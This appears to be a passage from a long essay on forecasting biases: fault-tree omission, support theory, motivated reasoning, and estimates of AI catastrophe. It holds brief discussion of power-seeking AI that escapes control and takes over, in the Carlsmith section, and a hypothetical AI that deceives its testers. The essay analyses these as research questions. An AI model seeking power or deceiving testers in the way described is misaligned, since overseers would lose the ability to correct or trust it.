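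The nuclear result qualifies the 2005 finding that specialists forecast no better in their own field. Expertise can apparently improve forecasts, even over 25 years, when the subject changes slowly and has a known set of candidates. However, AI catastrophe has no precedents, while nuclear proliferation already had several by 1988.

The researchers also used close calls in a more disciplined way than the experts in the earlier studies had, by recalculating the scores for histories that did not happen. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, but a nuclear war before that date would have eliminated it. Anyone who thinks one of these events nearly happened can therefore see how much it would have changed the result. For future disputes, Tetlock and his colleagues proposed that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets and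 keep a public score of who honours them.

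## Experiments on which possibilities people imagine

Tetlock wrote the lists of outcomes himself, so his accuracy scores couldn't show what happens when an important possibility is missing. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had already tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and left some of the reasons out.

Engineers use diagrams of this kind, called fault trees, to estimate how often a complex system such as a nuclear reactor will fail. The failure is at the top, and its possible causes branch out below it.

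### Missing branches

The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief such as vandalism, plus a seventh labeled "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

Some participants saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Had they allowed for the gap, they would have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". The averages appear in a later chapter by the same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

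| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the students who saw the full tree. They gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to everything else, a total of 46.8%. Students who saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed. For example, they gave the battery 43.2%, compared with 26.4% in the group that saw the full tree.

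The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with about 16% for the students. Only 29 mechanics took part, and different mechanics saw each tree, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

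The mechanics' remaining error can't be due to ignorance, because they all knew that cars have ignition systems. An AI researcher could likewise know of a scenario and still give it too little weight because nobody wrote it down.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of the overall frequency of starting failures than people who saw the full tree. A forecaster who lists only a few routes to catastrophe may therefore underestimate the overall chance of catastrophe, as well as prepare for the wrong one.

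Why people make this mistake is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. The first is that the missing causes don't come to mind. The second is that a fault could fit under more than one heading, so someone who thinks of a loose ignition wire files it under a branch that is still there. The third is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

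If the participants answered as they did only because they trusted the diagram, their answers were reasonable, since a competent engineer wouldn't normally leave the ignition out of a diagram of why a car won't start. Such trust is harder to justify for AI catastrophe, because nobody has seen one and nobody can be trusted to have included every possibility. Availability is also a bigger problem when an event has no precedent. Slovic and colleagues cite research by the geographer Robert Kates on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen.

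These studies show how an incomplete list of possibilities makes a forecast worse, whatever the reason it is incomplete. Because the experimenters removed the branches, the studies don't show that holding a theory would lead a forecaster to omit them.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offered a general account of results like these. It attaches judged probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities, which ordinary probability theory does not allow.

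Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence for it that the person judging takes into account. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory adds a rule about unpacking, which means splitting an event into named ways it could happen. "Homicide" has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", and usually has less. The longer description has no more support than the combined total for its two parts when people judge them separately. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes them think harder about ones they had already considered.

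Suppose a college student taking a statistics course must be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and someone guessing the major finds 7 units of support for each. The support for "not economics" should be 21, but the phrase doesn't bring all three other subjects fully to mind, so the person gives it only 14. They therefore judge the probability of economics to be 7/(7 + 14), or 33%, and the probability of "not economics" to be 67%.

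The person then judges the other three majors in the same way and gives each 33%. Those three add up to 100%, although the person had just given them 67% as a group. All four add up to 133%.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, put this problem to 115 students and staff at Stanford University. They mixed up the questions and used different names for the imaginary students, so that nobody would feel obliged to make the answers add up. Only 7 of the 115 gave the four majors a total of 100% or less.

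The total also depended on the course, and was higher for statistics and Western civilisation, which seemed relevant to all the majors, than for French literature and modern physics, which seemed relevant to none. Evidence that favours every option equally should leave their probabilities unchanged, because one option can gain only if another loses, but in these judgements it raised the probabilities of all the options. Rapid AI progress might have a similar effect, since it makes nearly every dramatic future easier to believe in, including futures that exclude each other.

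Estimates for separately named possibilities can add up to more than 100% even when naming a possibility gives no hint that it is likely. A researcher's question about psychology, for example, might suggest that psychology is a likely answer. To rule out such hints, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. The digits were random, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Professional experience doesn't eliminate the problem, which studies cited by Koehler and colleagues also found in doctors and options traders.

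When people divide probability between two descriptions, such as "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", their answers tend to add up to 100%, but the question's wording can influence how they divide it. A survey question about AI catastrophe will not normally reveal this influence.

### Unpacking wars that never happened

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tested this idea on experts on world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). A covering law is a general rule that is supposed to explain many events, such as the rule that nuclear weapons deter states from fighting one another. They first measured how committed the experts were to such laws, then asked them about claims that events had nearly contradicted those laws.

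The more strongly experts believed in a law, the more firmly they rejected close calls that threatened it. This matched Tetlock's 1998 results, and again the correlation couldn't show that the belief caused the rejection.

The experiments that followed avoided this weakness by changing the question instead of comparing experts. In one, specialists judged how likely the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was to end peacefully, and how likely it was to end more violently, as of successive dates during the crisis. These two probabilities have to add up to 100%, and the total was only slightly higher when experts judged violent endings as a single group.

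Experts also judged six kinds of violent ending separately, distinguished by such things as whether the fighting would have spread beyond the Caribbean and whether anyone would have used nuclear weapons. When Tetlock and Lebow added up the six probabilities, the sum was much higher than the probability experts had given to violence as a whole, and adding the probability of peace brought the total well above 100%. For example, an expert might give peace 70% and violence 30%, then give each of the six kinds of violence 10%, so that peace and the six kinds add up to 130%.

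Tetlock and Lebow found the same pattern when they asked experts about the rise of the West over several centuries. The experts judged alternatives to Western dominance to be much more likely after considering them one by one.

These results concern the same people's theories as the earlier correlations, but they suggest a different cause of narrowness. An expert can think a war was nearly impossible partly because nobody has asked how it would have started. Knowing the real outcome makes this worse, since it is easier to explain why the missiles left Cuba than to explain a war that never happened. Unpacking helps counter this hindsight bias, but it doesn't show which estimate is right, so the 60% in the example is not necessarily better than the 30%.

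In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock applied the method to forecasts. He asked participants to consider what might happen to Canada and Japan, first in broad terms and then through increasingly detailed scenarios. As they imagined more futures, the sum of their probabilities rose further above 100%. Foxes were affected most because they could see how each scenario might come true and raised its probability, while hedgehogs were more likely to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their theory.

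Requiring the answers to add up to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of holding together and a 20% chance of breaking up. The expert then considers five ways it could break up and gives each 10%, without changing the 80%. The total is now 130%. Scaled back to 100%, the chance of a break-up is 38%, nearly double the original figure, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

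It is usually easier to tell a good story about change than about continuity, so detailed scenarios tend to make change look too likely. Slovic and colleagues describe something similar in the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Scientists raised the remote possibility that new organisms might escape from laboratories. Public discussion made the danger more vivid without making it more probable, and leading researchers soon regretted mentioning it.

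An open-minded expert (a "fox") who takes every scenario seriously can end up further from the truth than a narrow-minded expert (a "hedgehog") who leaves possibilities out. This happens when the fox assigns probability to each new possibility without taking any away from the others.

### Explaining the other outcome

A simpler exercise is to ask someone to explain one or two alternatives. Psychologists already knew that explaining how something might happen makes people think it more likely, even when they know the outcome is hypothetical. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested a remedy in three experiments, reported in *Multiple Explanation* (1995). Some participants explained one possible outcome of an event, while others explained two. Everyone then judged how likely the outcomes were.

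Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. For instance, someone who had explained why a sports team might win could also benefit from explaining why it might win by a different margin. Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation prompts people to think of further alternatives on their own. This makes the exercise more promising than adding a missing scenario to a list, because the benefit could extend to scenarios that nobody has suggested.

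Explaining an alternative outcome worked only when people found that outcome plausible. Someone who explains a far-fetched outcome may conclude that if this is the best alternative, their original view must be right. A skeptic about AI risk who has to explain a takeover by robot soldiers might become more skeptical and learn nothing about less dramatic ways a takeover could happen.

Asking for too many alternatives can also backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and list ways it could have turned out differently. People asked to list ten found it difficult, and afterwards thought the real outcome was more inevitable than people asked to list only two did. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives.

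This appears to contradict Tetlock's finding that more scenarios led to higher probabilities, but the exercises were different. Tetlock supplied much of the structure and had his experts judge each scenario, while Sanna and his colleagues had people invent the alternatives themselves. People may overestimate the chance of catastrophe when they are given a list of scenarios, and underestimate it when they have to come up with a long list themselves.

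### Carlsmith's six premises and the reply to them

The same difficulty affects one of the best-known estimates of AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke one route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying them gives the chance that the whole sequence occurs by 2070:

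| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that are attractive to use but would seek power against their designers' wishes | 40% | 20.8% |
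| Some of the unsafe systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A fault tree for a car lists separate causes, any of which is enough to make it fail, so adding a cause raises the total probability. Carlsmith's six premises must all be true, so adding another would lower the product unless it were certain. If each of the six has a probability of 90%, the product is only 53%. A cautious person who never goes above 90% therefore cannot reach a higher estimate with this method, whatever the evidence.

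Small differences in the premises' probabilities also change the product a lot. With the last premise held at 95%, raising each of the other five by ten percentage points gives about 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives about 1.8%. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report used the same premises, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Splitting the question into steps showed them where they disagreed but did little to reduce the disagreement.

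A reader who forgets that each probability assumes the earlier premises will usually underestimate the overall probability. Engineers have made this mistake with fault trees. Slovic and colleagues mention the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. But the plant's electrical cables ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems. With AI, whatever made safe systems hard to build would probably also make it hard to stop unsafe ones from doing damage, so anyone who accepts the third premise should raise their probability for the fourth.

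Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave one of the highest overall estimates of the risk. In *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on many conditions all being met. Humanity has to find a way to make powerful AI safe and then use it properly, and failure at any stage could be fatal.

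An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that developers learn to make powerful systems safe in time. Three more things must then go right, each with a 70% chance if the earlier steps succeed: every leading company uses the method, it keeps working as the systems improve, and no thief or hostile government removes the safeguards. The chance that all four happen is about 21%. If any failure means catastrophe, the risk is about 79%, although none of the four probabilities seems especially low.

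The 5% and the 79% can't both be right, but each calculation leaves out outcomes that would bring its figure closer to the other. Carlsmith's product covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Even if safe systems were easy to build, somebody could use one to cause a disaster, so 5% is a minimum for AI catastrophe as a whole even if his probabilities are correct. The 21% is likewise a minimum for survival, because people could survive in ways the calculation doesn't count. A company might leave out the safeguards and cause an accident that frightens governments into acting, or the unsafe system might not be strong enough to take over. Someone who accepted every number in both calculations could consistently put the risk anywhere between 5% and 79%.

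Support theory predicts a further effect, even without any multiplication. Suppose a person finds 1 unit of support for "an AI catastrophe this century" and 9 for "no AI catastrophe", which makes the judged risk 10%. Naming particular routes to catastrophe (a takeover, an engineered plague, a war that AI starts) might double the support for catastrophe, while naming particular ways to avoid one might double the support for safety:

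| Description of catastrophe | Description of safety | Support | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single phrase | Single phrase | 1 against 9 | 10% |
| Named routes | Single phrase | 2 against 9 | 18% |
| Single phrase | Named routes | 1 against 18 | 5% |
| Named routes | Named routes | 2 against 18 | 10% |

The evidence about AI is the same in every row. Unpacking both sides returns the estimate to 10% only because the example doubles the support on each side, and nobody knows how to unpack two sides equally. Unpacking both would still be fairer than unpacking one. A worried forecaster who has spent years on routes to disaster could spend a day on ways things might turn out well, and a skeptic could do the reverse. If the probabilities on a forecaster's two lists add up to much more than 100%, the forecaster at least learns that neither list can be trusted.

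Carlsmith added a note to his report in May 2022 saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The odds had at least doubled, which could result from raising the probability of each of the first five premises by less than ten percentage points. The note didn't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers couldn't tell which of his beliefs had changed. In *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), he discussed why a danger can feel more real as it gets closer. He argued that people who expect to worry more once they see more powerful systems should worry more now. On that view, a forecaster's later alarm may come partly from an earlier failure of imagination rather than from new evidence.

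### Scoring claims about an unseen past

Nobody can rerun history to find out whether the Cuban missile crisis nearly became a war. But historians make many other claims about things they haven't seen, and new documents sometimes show who was right. *Predicting the Past*, by Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues (2025), proposes scoring these claims, which it calls retrodictions.

One of their examples concerns Britain's First World War debt to the United States, which it never finished repaying. A historian had concluded that the issue was effectively settled in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debt went on causing diplomatic tension for decades. His claim was a prediction about unread documents, but he hadn't presented it as one or said how confident he was.

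Gill and colleagues suggest four ways to do better:

- Historians could end an article with specific predictions about what sealed records contain, and say how sure they are. Two political scientists, Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth, did something like this in 2000 for the Soviet Union's retreat at the end of the Cold War.
- They could publish their predictions just before visiting an archive, as scientists register a hypothesis before an experiment.
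- Anyone could look for implied predictions in older books and check them against records that have since opened. Vague predictions would be hard to score, and their authors could easily explain failures away.
- Organisers could hold a tournament with recently released documents that the participants haven't seen. This would produce enough predictions to compare different kinds of historian.

The article is a proposal and has no test results, so it doesn't show whether foxes would beat hedgehogs at predicting the past, or whether someone who does well on one period would do well on another.

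Retrodiction also can't directly score a claim about what would have happened, because documents record only what did happen, but it can test what the claim implies. In the 1980s, someone who thought the Cuban missile crisis had been extremely dangerous could have predicted that Soviet forces on the island had short-range nuclear weapons ready for use against an invasion, while someone who thought the danger was exaggerated could have given this a low probability. Former Soviet officials revealed in 1992 that the weapons had been there. A deterrence theorist could still say that Khrushchev would never have allowed their use, but a forecast written beforehand would have shown how surprising the news should have been.

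Researchers can test judgements about what would have happened directly in simulated worlds. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, sponsored such tests in its FOCUS programme, which used the strategy game Civilization V. Participants learn how one game went and estimate how it would have gone if something had been different, for example if two countries had not formed an alliance. The organisers can return to that point, make the change and replay the game from there many times. If war breaks out in 30 of 100 runs, an expert who said that war was either inevitable or impossible is wrong.

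Organisers can therefore use a simulation to score claims that something almost happened, which they cannot do with an archive. They could also check whether a player's list of possible endings included the ones that occurred, and whether the player had reserved enough probability for endings not on the list. However, a game's designers have already decided what can happen in it, so a player who learns its rules well may become an excellent judge of the game without getting any better at noticing what is missing from a list of real futures.

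## Experiments on motivated reasoning and belief revision

The people who judged the incomplete car diagrams had nothing to gain by forgetting the ignition, but an AI researcher may have a job, a reputation or a cause that depends on whether AI is dangerous. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a person's wish to reach a conclusion affects how they look for or weigh evidence.

### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

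Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. A smoker, for example, might want to hear that cigarettes are harmless.

Kunda argues that people with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade an impartial observer, and that they give up the conclusion they want if they can't. The bias enters while they search for evidence. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university remembers her past successes more readily than her failures. She feels objective and doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought back different memories.

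Accuracy goals usually make people more careful. In one of the experiments Kunda reviews, Tetlock had participants judge a simulated murder trial. They were less swayed by whichever evidence they saw first if he told them, before they saw any of it, that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them afterwards made no difference. If the same holds for AI forecasters, asking them to defend an estimate in public will do little to correct how they interpreted evidence they saw years ago.

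In the 1970s, critics of the research on directional goals pointed out that prior beliefs could explain every experiment that was supposed to show motivated reasoning. A student with excellent marks who fails an exam may blame the exam to protect her pride, but given her record, a badly written exam is also a likely explanation.

### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known experiment in this field is open to the same objection. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and look for flaws in the rest. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against.

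Each student read about two studies, both of which the experimenters had made up. One concluded that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One followed murder rates over time, while the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results. Students saw the bare finding first, then the details along with criticisms and replies. On a scale from −8 to 8, they rated how convincing each study was:

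| Study's conclusion | Students in favour of the death penalty | Students against it |
|---|---|---|
| It deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| It does not deter murder | −1.8 | 0.1 |

By the end, supporters of the death penalty said they favoured it more than before, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they opposed it more, by 1.7 points. The experiment became famous because the same mixed evidence had apparently moved the two groups further apart.

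A less well-known result is that partway through, when the students had seen only a bare finding, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. Opponents became slightly more favourable (0.4) on learning that one study had found deterrence. But after reading the details and criticisms, they said this study had made them more hostile (−0.9). The extra material may have given them the objections they needed, which would fit Kunda's account.

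However, the students were estimating how much their own opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, note that later researchers measured opinions before and after people read the evidence, and that no replication of this kind has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), whose *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* is one of the replications they list, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate opinions extreme, but not often. The original experiment also had no control group. All 48 students read both studies, so nobody knows what they would have said after reading something else.

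### Evidence moves most people the right way

Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got nearly the same results, including the self-reported polarization. These people were part of a larger experiment that allowed a proper comparison, because it randomly assigned how much evidence each person read on either side. The larger experiment had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

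The polarization disappeared in this comparison. Reading two studies that found deterrence, instead of two that found none, made supporters about 0.68 points more favourable to the death penalty on a seven-point scale, and opponents about 0.23 points more favourable. The opponents' shift was too small to distinguish from no change, but it was in the opposite direction to the one the 1979 result would suggest. Beliefs about deterrence changed more clearly. Each study that found no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about half a point, and each study that found deterrence raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points.

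An experiment on the minimum wage, with 1,169 participants, gave similar results. Videos in favour of a higher wage raised support among its opponents by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and videos against it lowered support among its supporters by about half a point. Guess and Coppock also tested 2,122 Americans on gun control soon after the Orlando mass shooting of June 2016, when tempers were high, and again found no backlash among supporters or opponents. They saw a hint of backlash only among people who said the issue hardly mattered to them, whereas motivated reasoning would predict it among those who cared most. The effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of groups they had examined.

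Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people whose beliefs move away from the evidence. Still, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none that produced this reaction.

People can still weigh evidence unfairly. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined many experiments on whether people judge information more favorably when it suits their politics. They found a modest average correlation of 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals and conservatives. Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* found that participants argued against points they disagreed with, uncritically accepted points they agreed with, and chose sources that shared their views when they could. Attitudes did polarize in these experiments,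 especially among people with the strongest initial opinions.

Guess and Coppock chose what their participants read, so their experiments couldn't have detected a preference for friendly sources.

The two sets of results can also both be right, because a person can think a study is poor and still let it change their mind a little. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, built a formal model that covers both Bayesian and biased learners to examine when findings like those of 1979 are evidence of bias.

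### How unbiased people come to rate a study differently

Suppose an institute reports that an AI system deceives its testers. A careful institute reports deception 90% of the time when the system is deceptive and 10% of the time when it isn't, while a careless one reports it 90% of the time either way.

Two readers who reason correctly and don't care what the answer is both start with a 50% chance that the system is deceptive. One is 90% sure that the institute is careful, and the other only 30% sure. For the trusting reader, the chance that the institute would issue this report about an honest system is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. The likelihood ratio is 90/18, or 5, and this reader's estimate rises to 83%. For the distrustful reader, the chance of a false report is 66%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.4 and the estimate rises only to 58%.

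Readers can also disagree about the study's quality when they trusted the institute equally beforehand. The last two rows of this table show readers who were both 60% sure that it was careful, but who had different expectations about the system:

| Reader | System is deceptive: before | After | Institute is careful: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the institute | 50% | 83% | 90% | 83% |
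| Distrusts the institute | 50% | 58% | 30% | 19% |
| Expected deception | 80% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Doubted deception | 10% | 19% | 60% | 23% |

The reader who doubted deception now thinks the institute is probably careless, because a careful one would seldom have produced such a surprising report. This reader and the one who expected deception both multiplied their odds of deception by 2.1, even though the doubter's view of the institute might look like motivated reasoning to an onlooker.

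Suppose another institute, whose staff would always lean toward reassurance if they were careless, now reports that the system is honest. The two reports cancel out, and the readers return to their 80% and 10% estimates of deception. The reader who expected deception gives a 51% chance that the alarming institute was careful and a 23% chance that the reassuring one was. The doubter gives 19% and 55%. Their ratings are lopsided, as in the death-penalty experiment, but neither reader had a motive and their views on deception did not move apart. Edwards and Smith (1996) described the polarization in that experiment as a logical consequence of the lopsided ratings, but in this example polarization doesn't follow from them.

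Unbiased people can also polarize. For example, two readers may both start at 50% but trust opposite institutes, each giving one 90% trust and the other 30%. The same pair of reports then moves one reader to 79% and the other to 21%. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue more generally that people can polarize even when they evaluate the evidence without bias.

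Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raise a related objection to the usual experiments on political reasoning. In these experiments, everyone reads the same study, but half see its conclusion reversed. This changes both whether readers like the conclusion and whether they find it plausible, and either could explain a harsher rating. Assigning the conclusions at random doesn't separate the two effects.

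Prior beliefs justify discounting a surprising report only once. The doubter in the table can reasonably lower their trust in the institute from 60% to 23% because of the report, but discounting the report again with the lower figure would count the same doubt twice and leave them at about 12% instead of 19%. A person who does this repeatedly could dismiss any number of surprising studies one at a time.

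### Ideology, offence and conspiracy theories

Researchers also disagree about who reasons most rigidly. Bowes and colleagues brought together psychologists who had published opposing answers: conservatives, people at both political extremes, or no group in particular. The team listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and agreed on only one, how far people change their minds when given evidence.

Participants rated the accuracy of a political claim from 0 to 100, read that university research supported it, and rated it again. Each claim that pleased the left had a matching claim that pleased the right. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People at the extremes also moved less, but only by about 1.0 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity. Ideology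 therefore barely predicts how a given person will respond.

More than half of the participants moved toward the evidence on every topic, while between 11% and 25% moved away from it. The study can't show how many of the latter were reacting against the evidence, because it had no control group that rated the claims twice without seeing any, and some people give a different number the second time anyway. Some participants may also have raised their ratings because it was obvious what the researchers were looking for. The evidence was short and one-sided, and the study set no standard for how far a reasonable person should have moved.

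*Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger signs of motivated reasoning. In five experiments, 7,040 participants read scientific abstracts that were identical except for how morally welcome the conclusion was. Participants who took offence were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible or deny that science could answer the question. They were also more likely to endorse contradictory complaints, such as that the researchers were both unintelligent and crafty manipulators, or that the findings were both preposterous and old news.

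A low prior belief explains why someone would call a finding preposterous, but not why they would also call it old news. The experiments therefore separate motivated reasoning from low prior belief better than the death-penalty study did. The complaints resemble the belief-system defences of Tetlock's political experts, who also gave several excuses at once. But when a survey lists criticisms, respondents can easily tick all of them to register dislike. Clark and colleagues also couldn't randomise who was offended by the conclusions, only the conclusions themselves, and someone can complain about a study and still learn from it.

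In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a belief they held. For 506 of them it was a conspiracy theory, and for the other 449 it was another claim that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience. Each person then had a short conversation with OpenAI's AI model GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the belief with facts. Confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for the other beliefs. Conspiracy theories ought to be hard to change with evidence, since believers are often said to need them.

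The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and this made no detectable difference. They concluded that the facts, rather than the messenger, lowered people's confidence. That is plausible, but everyone in the study had a debunking conversation, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Confidence would likely have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers excluded people whose initial confidence was under 50%, and high scores tend to drift down when people answer again. An earlier experiment by three members of the team had found a lasting reduction in conspiracy beliefs.

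The size of the change is also compatible with motivated reasoning. A 10-point fall was about 12% of the starting level, so the typical believer's confidence dropped from roughly 85% to 75%. The evidence reduced believers' confidence but didn't come close to persuading most of them.

### A talk on AI extinction at Harvard

Few studies have measured how people's estimates of AI risk change in response to arguments. One is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, whose estimate was among the highest from Carlsmith's reviewers. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions.

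About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They answered the adapted AI Impacts question by choosing among seven ranges, on the assumption that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't move at all: 29 went up, 6 went down and 54 gave the same answer twice. The change depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject:

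| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already knew the arguments had little to learn from the talk, which alone could produce this pattern. Stubbornness could also produce it if people who know the subject well have committed themselves to a position. The survey gives no way to choose between these explanations. The downward shift among the self-described experts comes from two people.

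The study had no control group that attended a different talk or answered the questions twice with no talk in between, so the rise may partly reflect a wish to agree with the speaker, although the answers were anonymous. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two researchers. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to fill in both. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people who had changed their minds may have felt that they had known little before.

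After about an hour with one advocate and a questioner, newcomers were more worried and also more confident. Their average confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any group. This confidence could easily be premature, because an hour may be enough to learn the main argument for a danger but not the best replies to it.

### Motives in forecasts of AI catastrophe

It is easy to think of reasons why an expert might want AI to be dangerous, or want it to be safe. All of these are hypotheses:

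- An employee of an AI company has a reason to believe that the company's products won't kill anyone. The staff of an organisation founded to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to look for other work if the danger turned out to be small.
- Donors who fear extinction fund research into it, and a researcher who keeps lowering the estimate may worry about the next grant. Investors and academic departments can exert the opposite pressure.
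- Colleagues reward loyalty. Someone whose friends all expect disaster pays a social price for doubting it, and so does someone whose friends all find the idea ridiculous.
- Believing that your work might save humanity gives it great meaning, while an engineer who expects AI to cure diseases has a mission as well.
- A skeptic may fear sounding like a science-fiction fan. A person who has warned the public for years may fear having to say that it was a false alarm.

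Career choices can also make risk estimates look motivated when they aren't. People who think AI will probably destroy humanity may refuse to help build it, so those who remain in the laboratories will have lower estimates of the risk even if their salaries never influenced their thinking. Kestin and Soares mention this selection effect as one possible reason for low estimates among AI researchers. Similarly, people tend to join safety organisations because they are already worried.

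A motive can be found for any conclusion, so pointing to one in an opponent proves very little. Nearly everyone would prefer not to die in an AI catastrophe, so ordinary wishful thinking should lower the estimates of both camps. It can't explain why a worried forecaster resists reassuring news. The forecaster may have a stake in earlier warnings or strong prior grounds for doubting the news.

None of the experiments above randomly assigned AI experts a motive and measured its effect on their forecasts. The tournament organisers suggested that participants were searching for confirmation, but people can look for support for a belief out of habit, without a motive. Mitchell and Tetlock (2025) warn in *Psychological Elitism* that people who diagnose hidden motives in others can seldom establish independently what drove a judgement, and may have the same distortions themselves.

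Researchers could separate motive from prior belief by changing the motive while keeping the evidence the same. They could have a group of AI experts make reputational bets, like those of Tetlock's political experts, on the result of a planned safety test. Before releasing the result, they could tell a random half of the experts that their revised forecasts will appear under their names, and promise the others anonymity. The two halves would start with similar beliefs on average, so if the named experts revised less, publicity would be the likely cause. The bets would also show how far each expert should have revised, and therefore whether the named experts revised too little or the anonymous ones too much.

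## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

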